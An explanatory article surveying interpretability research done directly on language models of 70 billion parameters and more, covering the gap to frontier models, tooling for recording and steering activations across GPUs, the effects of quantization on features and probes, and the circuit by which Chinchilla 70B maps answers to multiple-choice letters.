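# Interpretability studies carried out directly on language models of 70 billion parameters and more

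## Which very large models have been studied from the inside, and how near the frontier are they?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It computes this prediction using billions of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. No engineer writes the procedure that these numbers carry out, so interpretability researchers infer it by recording the intermediate values the model computes (its activations), changing some of them, and observing what happens.

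Most of what interpretability researchers know comes from very small models. The founding study of circuits in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, examined two-layer models. A much-cited later study traced how the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues gave both studies as examples of work done far from the state of the art. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, also from 2023, used a single-layer model with 512 neurons, according to *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a blog post by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire also reports that frontier models, the most capable at a given date, have passed a trillion parameters.

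Applying the small-model results to frontier models assumes that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. A team at OpenAI under Chris Olah stated this claim, which it called universality, in 2020 in work on image-recognition networks. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* lists it as one of three claims on which the field rests, and calls all three speculative.

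A direct result on a very large model can be used to check what small models suggest. Extrapolation from small models cannot show that a method still gives readable results when a model has thousands of components, and it cannot explain a behaviour that small models lack. For example, Lieberum and colleagues tested several sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. The version with 7 billion parameters picked the right letter 26% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, while the version with 70 billion managed 68%. The smaller model has no working circuit for the skill from which to extrapolate. However, a direct result holds for only one model and usually for one task, so a mechanism found in one model of 400 billion parameters may still be missing from another.

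Few researchers work on models that large. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) measured this shortage in *NNsight and NDIF*, a paper that presents a software library and a shared computing service for experiments on huge models. They started with the 411 works in the bibliography of a recent interpretability survey and excluded surveys, library reports, papers without experiments, papers that dealt only with closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, and everything from before 2019. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model used and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Where they found no score, mostly for older BERT-type models, they estimated it from models of similar size.

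Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had come out by then. Only a few papers studied models that scored 70% or above. The gap in size also grew. In 2019–2020 the median open model released had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model studied, and in 2024 it had 10.3 times as many.

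Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this gap partly to an earlier lack of capable open models and partly to engineering, since a model of 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run. Their sample comes from a single bibliography, so it reflects the tastes of whoever compiled it. They also have a stake in the result, because they built a service to close the gap they measured. Either problem seems unlikely to produce a fourfold change in the size ratio, but the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages. The count also stops in 2024, before the two largest models in the table below existed.

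### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

A transformer is a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, called the **residual stream**. Every layer adds its output to this vector rather than overwriting it, so information from an early layer can remain available to a much later one.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. An **attention head** copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position it can draw on, and gives more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. It then writes the weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors into the residual stream. An **MLP** (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position using only that vector.

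After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and gets one score for every token in its vocabulary. Such a score is a **logit**. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, one can write the logits of Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each, in the way that Lieberum and colleagues do:

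$$\text{logits} = W_U \,\frac{1}{\text{RMS}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{80}\Big( m_\ell + \sum_{i=1}^{64} h_\ell^i \Big)$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^i$ is the output of head $i$ in that layer, and RMS is a scaling factor (the root mean square of the final vector). If the scaling factor is held fixed, each of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs contributes separately to the score of each possible answer, and researchers can calculate all the contributions from a single run. This is very useful at 70 billion parameters, where rerunning the model for every component takes a lot of compute.

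A component's direct contribution is only part of its influence, because later components also take its output as input. **Activation patching** measures the rest. For example, researchers can run the model on a multiple-choice question whose right answer is D and save the output of one head. They then run the model on a question whose right answer is B, replace that head's output with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from B towards D. If it moves a lot, the head carries information about which letter is correct. Researchers can also patch a single connection by subtracting the head's original output from one later component's input and adding the saved output, so that only that component receives the altered value.

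After enough of these experiments, researchers arrive at a **circuit**, a set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. A known problem with the method is that a patched run mixes activations from two texts, producing a combination that may never occur in normal use.

A **linear probe** is simpler. A researcher collects activations for, say, a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the activations $x$ of the true sentences and negative for the others. If this works on new sentences, the activations contain the distinction in an easily readable form, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

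For a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) does not need that. It is a second, smaller network, which learns to rebuild the large model's activations out of a big dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, under the constraint that only a few of them may be active at once:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \text{most } f_i(x) = 0$$

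Researchers hope that each dictionary entry stands for one concept, and they call an entry that does a **feature**. Goodfire claims only that the directions "often correspond to human-understandable concepts", not that they always do. An SAE always leaves some of the activation unexplained, and people (or other language models) have to label the entries by looking at the texts that activate them.

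**Steering** means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, $x \to x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE or the difference between two averages. If adding the supposed "French" direction makes the model answer in French, that is causal evidence, which reading the activations cannot provide.

### The models

Six models account for most of the anchors. In the table, the open models' release dates come from the research institute Epoch AI, and the other figures come from the developers' publications.

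| Model | Developer | Release | Layers | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | DeepMind | March 2022 (paper only) | 80 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 80 | 70 billion | 70 billion | about 15 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 126 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion |
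| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | December 2024 | 80 | 70 billion | 70 billion | about 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 61 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 61 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |

Five of the six models have open weights. The exception is Chinchilla, whose weights DeepMind never released. All seven researchers on the circuit study worked at Google DeepMind, and nobody outside the company can repeat their experiments on the same model.

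The last two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, many parallel MLPs, called "experts", replace the single MLP, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Because the other experts aren't used, the active parameter count is much smaller than the total. The Llamas and Chinchilla are dense models, which use every parameter on every token. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are also reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They were developed from the base models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and the token counts in the table are for those base models.

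Total parameters are a poor guide to how much went into a model. The usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

with $N$ the active parameters and $D$ the training tokens. The 6 counts arithmetic operations. On the way forward through the network, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about four operations more. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives $6 \times 405 \cdot 10^{9} \times 15.6 \cdot 10^{12}$, or about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives $6 \times 37 \cdot 10^{9} \times 14.8 \cdot 10^{12}$, about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. So the nominally smaller Llama took more than eleven times as much compute as the base of DeepSeek-R1.

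Epoch AI publishes its own compute estimates and a capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3, are included for comparison.

| Model | $6ND$ (base model) | Epoch AI's compute estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 122.7 |
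| Llama 3.3 70B | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 127.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 139.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 126.0 |
| Grok 3 | – | $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ | 139.2 |

The close match for Llama 405B is only a weak check, because Epoch may well have done the same calculation. The higher figures for the two reasoning models presumably include training done after the base model. Epoch rates its estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 3 as "likely", a step below the "confident" rating it gives Llama 405B.

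Even with generous error bars, these models' capability scores don't closely track their training compute. Llama 405B took nearly twice the compute of GPT-4, and Grok 3 took about nine times as much as Llama 405B. DeepSeek-R1 scores almost the same as Grok 3 on capability but took a hundredth of the compute. It also took less than either of the 70-billion-parameter Llamas, which both score far lower.

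Which of the six models is largest depends on the measure. Kimi K2 Thinking has the most total parameters, but Llama 405B used by far the most training compute and does by far the most arithmetic per token. Kimi is also the most capable, though this is due at least as much to newer training methods as to size. It therefore matters which measure someone means when they claim that a mechanism changes with scale. Experiments on Llama 405B can test claims about wide, deep, dense networks, but they reveal little about how reasoning training changes a model's internals. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are better suited to that question.

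### How far behind the frontier

There is a gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, and another between the best open models and those that researchers have studied from the inside.

Epoch AI measured the first of these for January to May 2026 and found that open models trailed by four months on average. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date at which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because Epoch refitted the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The lag grows to six months if the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher than the leader's.

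The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points equals about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

Open models may be even further behind than this suggests. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

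The most recent scores give mixed evidence on whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. In October, the company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its composite index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap had widened from 3 points to 12, but the tests had changed as well as the models, so it is hard to know how much of the widening is real. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, a trade-press report, says that Moonshot has since released the weights and that the gap is narrowing. It bases the second claim partly on K3.1 Pro beating Astra on a financial research benchmark, which is weak evidence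 because it is one benchmark in one field. Closed models have also improved since October, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open model takes to match an earlier frontier score. By this measure, on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo, the next model he names, was 177. All these estimates together suggest a lag of roughly three to seven months, with the higher end more likely on tests that developers cannot train for.

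The models in the tables are much further back than that. By December 2026 Kimi K2 Thinking was 13 months old, DeepSeek-R1 nearly two years, Llama 405B well over two years, and Chinchilla more than four and a half. Epoch's scores show roughly when frontier models reached similar levels. Kimi K2 Thinking falls between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, so closed models passed its level more than a year and a half before December 2026. DeepSeek-R1 falls between OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, both from late 2024. Llama 405B is level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Llama 3 70B is slightly below the original GPT-4. Each score is uncertain by several points either way, so these matches could easily shift by one model generation. The top score in Epoch's table from May 2026 is 159.4, for GPT-5.5 Pro, 14 points above Kimi K2 Thinking and 30 above Llama 405B.

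The scores don't show how much this matters for interpretability. Two models with the same score may compute their answers quite differently, as the pairing of Grok 3 with DeepSeek-R1 suggests, given the hundredfold difference in compute. Developers of closed models disclose little about how they are built, and Epoch has no compute figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the current leaders are closer to Llama 405B or Kimi K2 in architecture, the one respect that would help in choosing an anchor.

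## How do researchers record and change the activations of a model too large for one machine?

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB at 16-bit precision (two bytes per parameter). An H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to run such models, has 80 GB of memory. In *Llama 3.1 405B multinode server*, a guide to running the model on a research cluster, Ngotiaoco and Shad calculate that the weights alone need at least 11 H100s. Texts of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens, require a twelfth, because the model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which take up another 123 GB. A server (or "node") usually holds at most eight GPUs, so the model needs at least two servers, and their setup uses 16 GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model at the same precision needs 140 GB and fits on two GPUs in one machine.

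Engineers can put different layers on different machines, which they call pipeline parallelism, or divide each layer between GPUs, which they call tensor parallelism. With tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of each weight matrix. For a simple MLP spread over eight GPUs, the output is

$$m = \sum_{k=1}^{8} W_{\text{out}}^{(k)}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}^{(k)}\,x\big)$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $W_{\text{in}}^{(k)}$ and $W_{\text{out}}^{(k)}$ are the slices on GPU $k$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each GPU computes one term of the sum. The GPUs then exchange their terms and add them up, so that all eight hold the same complete $m$. A researcher who saves the value on one GPU before the exchange gets only a fragment of the activation, while one who saves it on every GPU afterwards gets eight identical copies.

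Large models usually run on inference servers, programs that keep the GPUs busy by processing many requests at once but make activations harder to record. With continuous batching, the server merges requests as they arrive and puts their tokens end to end in one long array, so neighbouring rows may come from unrelated texts. With chunked prefill, it splits a long prompt into pieces and runs them in separate passes, so the activations for one document arrive in several batches. A researcher who saves only the raw arrays can't tell which vector belongs to which token.

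### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the previous ones, so decode is much slower per token.

Training an SAE requires activations from a huge amount of text, but researchers can collect them using only prefill, the step in which a model processes its prompt. Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so a text produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, whether the model generates it or processes it as a prompt. Goodfire generated its texts in advance and fed them to Kimi K2 Thinking as prompts.

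Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, and ran each copy of the model on eight GPUs. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The server captures the residual stream just after a layer's MLP has added its output. By then the GPUs have already exchanged their partial results, so there is nothing to reassemble.
2. It copies the captured vectors into a reserved area of the same GPU's memory. This copy is fast, and the model can continue with the next layer. The server also places a small record in a queue, with the location of the vectors, the texts they came from and a signal that fires once the copy is complete.
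3. A separate thread on the ordinary processor (CPU) waits for that signal and moves the vectors into main memory.
4. Another thread cuts each batch back into individual texts. It labels every piece with the text's identifier, the position of its tokens and the number of its chunk, then compresses the result and writes it to disk.

Goodfire recorded one layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. The compressed files take up about 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes per token, which is about what one would expect for a compressed vector of several thousand two-byte numbers. Recording all 61 layers this way would produce about 2,000 TB.

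Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten nodes processed 3 billion tokens in just under six hours. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive rate, the job would take 347 days (Goodfire rounds this up to "over a year"). This comparison overstates the pipeline's speedup because it sets ten fast nodes against one slow process. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would take close to a week, which makes the pipeline about 28 times faster.

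Steering during prefill alone isn't enough to alter reasoning while the model is writing it. Goodfire says it built live steering on the same server but doesn't describe the implementation.

### Shared access through NNsight and NDIF

Goodfire's overnight run used 80 GPUs, far more than most university groups can get. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the NNsight library and a computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), so that many researchers could experiment on a single loaded copy of a model.

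A researcher writes the experiment in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks. Before executing the code, NNsight converts it into an **intervention graph**, which records the operations and the points where they attach to the model. Some attachments, called getters, copy a value out of the model's computation, and others, called setters, write a value back in. The graph must not contain loops. For instance, a researcher can't use a value from layer 50 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 50 depends on layer 10.

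In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a few lines of code take the model's representation of "Colosseum" at layer 5 and insert it into a sentence about the Louvre. The model then places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. To run an experiment like this on a larger model, the researcher adds `remote=True`, and NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. For Llama 405B, every GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the weights. One GPU gathers the results, and NDIF returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

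Sending a graph, rather than sending the activations back and forth, avoids moving huge vectors over the internet and lets several people use one copy of the model without disturbing each other's experiments. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for the same purpose, runs arbitrary code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay but saved the time it takes to load the weights. Overall, it was faster than a private machine for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

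NDIF ran a pilot programme for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, and has since widened access. On its *Get Started* page, NDIF describes several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models as free and open for public use. However, according to its page *The Fabric*, it restricts the publicly funded computers to education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. In June 2026 NDIF listed Llama 3.1 70B and 8B as "hot", and Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", presumably meaning that it loads the larger two on request.

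NDIF has one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with smaller A40s. The H200 node has about 1.1 TB of memory, enough for Llama 405B at 16 bits or DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, but not both at once. Kimi K2 Thinking wasn't on the June list.

### vLLM-Lens

A newer tool adds interpretability functions to vLLM, another widely used inference server. Its package page, *vLLM-lens*, lists Alan Cooney as the developer and links to a UK government code repository. The tool reads vLLM's record of where each request begins and ends in a batch, and applies steering only to the tokens of requests that include it. Steering has to run on every GPU that shares a layer because it changes the computation, but one GPU is enough for saving activations.

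*vLLM-Lens*, the 2026 post announcing the tool, compares how fast several tools produced 1,000 answers from OPT-30B while saving activations from one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as the Hugging Face Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, which is popular for work on small models. Saving activations reduced speed by about 20% compared with plain vLLM. The developers ran these tests on the cluster they had tuned their tool for. They also found that a forthcoming version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on a single GPU, so the large gap with NNsight is probably temporary.

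The developers applied three lie-detection probes to 371 role-playing dialogues. This took 3 minutes 22 seconds on DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters) and 4 minutes 26 seconds on Kimi K2.5 (a trillion parameters). Each run used four nodes with four H100 GPUs each. Anyone with 16 such GPUs can therefore now run this kind of experiment on an open trillion-parameter model in minutes.

### What the engineering leaves out

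These tools make some kinds of evidence much easier to gather than others. vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, and Goodfire captured the residual stream at a single layer. This is enough to train a probe or an SAE, or to steer the model, but not to identify which attention head or MLP added a piece of information. An SAE trained on one layer may also miss concepts that the model represents only in earlier or later layers.

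The attention pattern, the set of weights that a head gives to earlier tokens, is particularly hard to record because fast servers compute attention in one fused operation and never store the pattern. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* presents a rival tool that also captures queries, keys, values and MLP activations. It captures 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's built-in extraction feature, but it can't save attention patterns without changes to the attention code. Researchers who need the patterns have to use slower software or recalculate them from the queries and keys.

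Circuit analysis also needs many more runs than probing. In the first version of their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reported that patching one MLP layer of Llama 3 70B on a batch of 32 prompts took about 2.3 seconds on eight A100 GPUs. At that speed, patching each of the 5,120 heads of a model like Chinchilla 70B would take a little over three hours. Patching each of the roughly 13 million pairs of heads would take nearly a year. Researchers studying models this large have to choose a few components in advance, use fewer prompts or drop experiments that would be routine on GPT-2.

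### Quantization

Memory is the other constraint, and the usual remedy is quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision. The simplest method rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step size $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{127} \ \text{ for 8 bits}$$

With 4 bits, the divisor is 7 instead of 127, so the steps are about 18 times as wide. With 8-bit integers (INT8), Llama 405B needs 405 GB and fits on one node of eight H100s. The belief-tracking runs on the Llama models used INT8, and a test of introspection in open models used FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The vLLM-Lens run on Kimi K2.5 must also have used fewer than 16 bits per weight, because its 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory and the model's trillion weights would take 2,000 GB at 16 bits each.

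Quantization could mislead researchers because a direction found in the full-precision model may no longer fit the quantized one, or because the quantized model may compute its answers differently. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested SAE features on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan ran the original and quantized versions of each model on the same text, passed both sets of activations through the same SAE, and correlated each feature's activity across the two runs. A feature "survived" if the correlation exceeded 0.9. The last column shows perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

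| Precision | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Duan emphasises the INT7 row, where Gemma's predictions improved although nearly a fifth of its features degraded. The improvement may be partly noise, since predictions got worse at INT8, which is closer to the original. The INT4 figures are probably too pessimistic for practical use, because Duan used plain rounding, which badly damaged the model's predictions, and more careful 4-bit methods make smaller errors. Features with high peak activations held up much better than those with low ones. At INT6, 92% of Gemma's features in the top quarter survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

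Steering directions seem more robust to quantization. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) extracted them separately at each precision and compared them with the 16-bit directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.989–0.998 for INT8 and 0.945–0.990 for NF4, a common 4-bit format. The Llama model it tested had the lowest 4-bit values.

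Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that such numbers mean little by themselves, because two estimates of the same direction also differ by chance. Suppose a researcher finds a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If the researcher splits the prompts in half and repeats the calculation on each half, the expected similarity between the two results is about

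$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

with $n$ prompts of each kind, $d$ entries in the activation vector, and $\rho$ the distance between the two averages in units of the spread within each group. A similarity of 0.99 between two precisions is therefore hard to interpret without $n$ and $\rho$.

Varshney then applied this standard to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At INT8, the refusal direction had a similarity of 0.9999 to the original, and he detected no movement. At INT4, the similarity was 0.9647, an angle of about 15 degrees. Chance alone doesn't explain this change, because directions computed from two halves of the data within the INT4 model had an average similarity of 0.9803, with a spread of 0.0052.

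For probes, Varshney cites another study by Duan, which covered 840 quantized cases and found a typical loss of 0.002 to 0.006 in AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC depends only on how the examples rank, so if quantization shifts all scores by the same amount, AUC stays the same but a probe with a fixed threshold starts to misclassify. In Varshney's simulation of such a shift, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 55%. He also cites work by Kadadekar in which 4-bit models refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often, although the quality of their output held up. Because the behaviour changed, an explanation of refusal in the quantized model might not apply to the original.

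On this evidence, INT8 is unlikely to explain a strong effect in Llama 405B, but a 4-bit result needs to be checked at higher precision before it is treated as a finding about the original model. Even the conclusion about INT8 is partly an extrapolation, because Duan's feature measurements and Varshney's own come from models at least 150 times smaller.

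## How does Chinchilla 70B turn a known answer into the right letter?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model must identify the correct option and then output the letter next to it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called the ability to link options to letters "symbol binding" and found that it varies greatly between models. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues traced symbol binding inside Chinchilla 70B, which appears to be the first circuit analysis of a language model this large. They studied how the model gets from an option it has already identified to A, B, C or D, but not how it retrieves the facts behind the answer.

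They chose this task for two reasons. First, circuit analysis had worked well on algorithmic tasks, where applying a simple rule to the text gives the right output, and picking a letter is such a task. Second, small models could already do the tasks in earlier studies, but the smaller versions of Chinchilla fail at this one. The table shows their accuracy on MMLU when each prompt begins with five solved examples, compared with 25% for guessing.

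| Chinchilla version | Scored by letter | Scored by the text of the option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion version does a little better when the score depends on the wording of the options, so it seems to have some of the knowledge without being able to express it as a letter. Since 32% is not far above chance, Lieberum and colleagues also built a test that needs no knowledge. A typical question asks which option corresponds to "concent", with the options "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". Only the 70-billion version beat chance. The smaller versions had the same average loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) as a uniform guess among four letters, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. They put their probability on A, B, C and D, as the format requires, but did not favor the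 correct one.

The number of parameters may not explain why only the largest version has this skill. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the cause is that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and the smaller versions also trained on less text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, projects about 205 billion training tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters. The 7-billion version was presumably trained on fewer than that, while Chinchilla 70B was trained on 1.4 trillion. A small model trained on more multiple-choice questions might well learn to pick letters.

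### Finding the components that write the letter

For the circuit analysis, Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla 70B does particularly well, assuming that the circuit would be easier to find there. One of their example prompts comes from sociology, one of four subjects on which Chinchilla scores above 90%. Their results therefore describe the model on questions it usually gets right, and may not apply to questions on which it is unsure.

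Each prompt contains one question and no solved examples. The four options follow on separate lines, each preceded by its letter in brackets, and the prompt ends with "Answer: (". Without that open bracket, the model would spread its probability over several near-identical tokens, such as the letter with and without a leading space.

With the final scaling factor held fixed, a component whose output on prompt $p$ is $f(p)$ contributes the following to the logits:

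$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}_p}\, W_U\, f(p)$$

where $\text{RMS}_p$ is the scaling factor saved from the same run. This is the component's **direct effect**. It contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, but only the numbers for A, B, C and D matter here. Lieberum and colleagues subtract the mean of these four:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}}(p) = \Delta_{ABCD}(p) - \operatorname*{mean}_{ABCD}\big[\Delta_{ABCD}(p)\big]$$

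A component's net direct effect is its direct effect on the correct letter's logit minus its mean direct effect on the logits of all four answer letters. Subtracting the mean removes any amount added equally to all four logits, since that doesn't change which letter has the highest logit.

As an invented example, suppose that B is correct and that one head adds 0.2 to the logit of A, 1.4 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.3 to D. The mean is 0.5, so the net contributions are −0.3, 0.9, −0.4 and −0.2, and the head's net direct effect is 0.9, the figure for B. If the rest of the model gave the four letters equal logits, this head alone would raise B's share of the probability among them from 25% to 52%. A head that added 2.0 to each letter would have a net direct effect of zero, even though it would make the model much more likely to answer with a letter instead of some other word.

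The method therefore misses components that only narrow the output down to the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues found several of these in their early experiments and set them aside. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would have included them, but it would have mixed choosing between the letters with recognizing that the answer should be a letter.

When the net direct effect is averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs account for 80% of the summed positive effect. These 32 heads and 13 MLPs make up less than 1% of the components. The other 20% comes from many components that each contribute very little. The 80% figure leaves out components whose effect is consistently negative, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy depends on the 45.

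### What happens when the 45 components are patched

To measure that, Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 components at once. They took the components' outputs from a question whose answer was, say, D, inserted them into a run on an unrelated question with a different correct letter, and checked whether the model now answered D. For comparison, they scored an ordinary run on the D question against D, which gives the best result one could expect, and against the other question's letter, which shows how well a mismatched answer does. They used 128 prompts for each correct letter and found that the patch recovered "most of the loss and accuracy", as shown in a chart.

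This is good evidence that the 45 components are enough to carry the choice of letter to the output, but weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole. The inserted outputs already contain the results of the model's earlier computation on the D question, so the experiment would succeed however the model had arrived at D. Lieberum and colleagues point out that this kind of patching finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that separates the earlier steps from the later ones, and can't find every component involved.

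Patching one component at a time and measuring the change in the final logit gives that component's **total effect**, which includes its influence through later components. The total effects of the 45 components matched their direct effects only loosely, whereas the two would be close if the components mostly wrote straight to the output.

Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) has a small direct effect and a very large total effect. Lieberum and colleagues explain that this is because the head supplies information to other heads, which then write the letter.

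The researchers have no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects have much smaller total effects. One guess is that later parts of the model reduce logits that have become too large. Patching may also cause the mismatch by mixing activations from two different prompts, or the calculation of direct effects may be inaccurate because it holds the scaling factor fixed.

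Work on another model makes some of these guesses more plausible. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which can't do the letter task, on 1,209 prompts that ask for simple facts. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output from other prompts and recorded how later layers responded. Often, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer and partly made up for the loss. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less once the token's lead had shrunk. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A component can therefore contribute a lot in an ordinary run and still seem unimportant when researchers patch it. The late MLPs also do roughly what Lieberum and colleagues guessed, although in a smaller model and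 on a different task.

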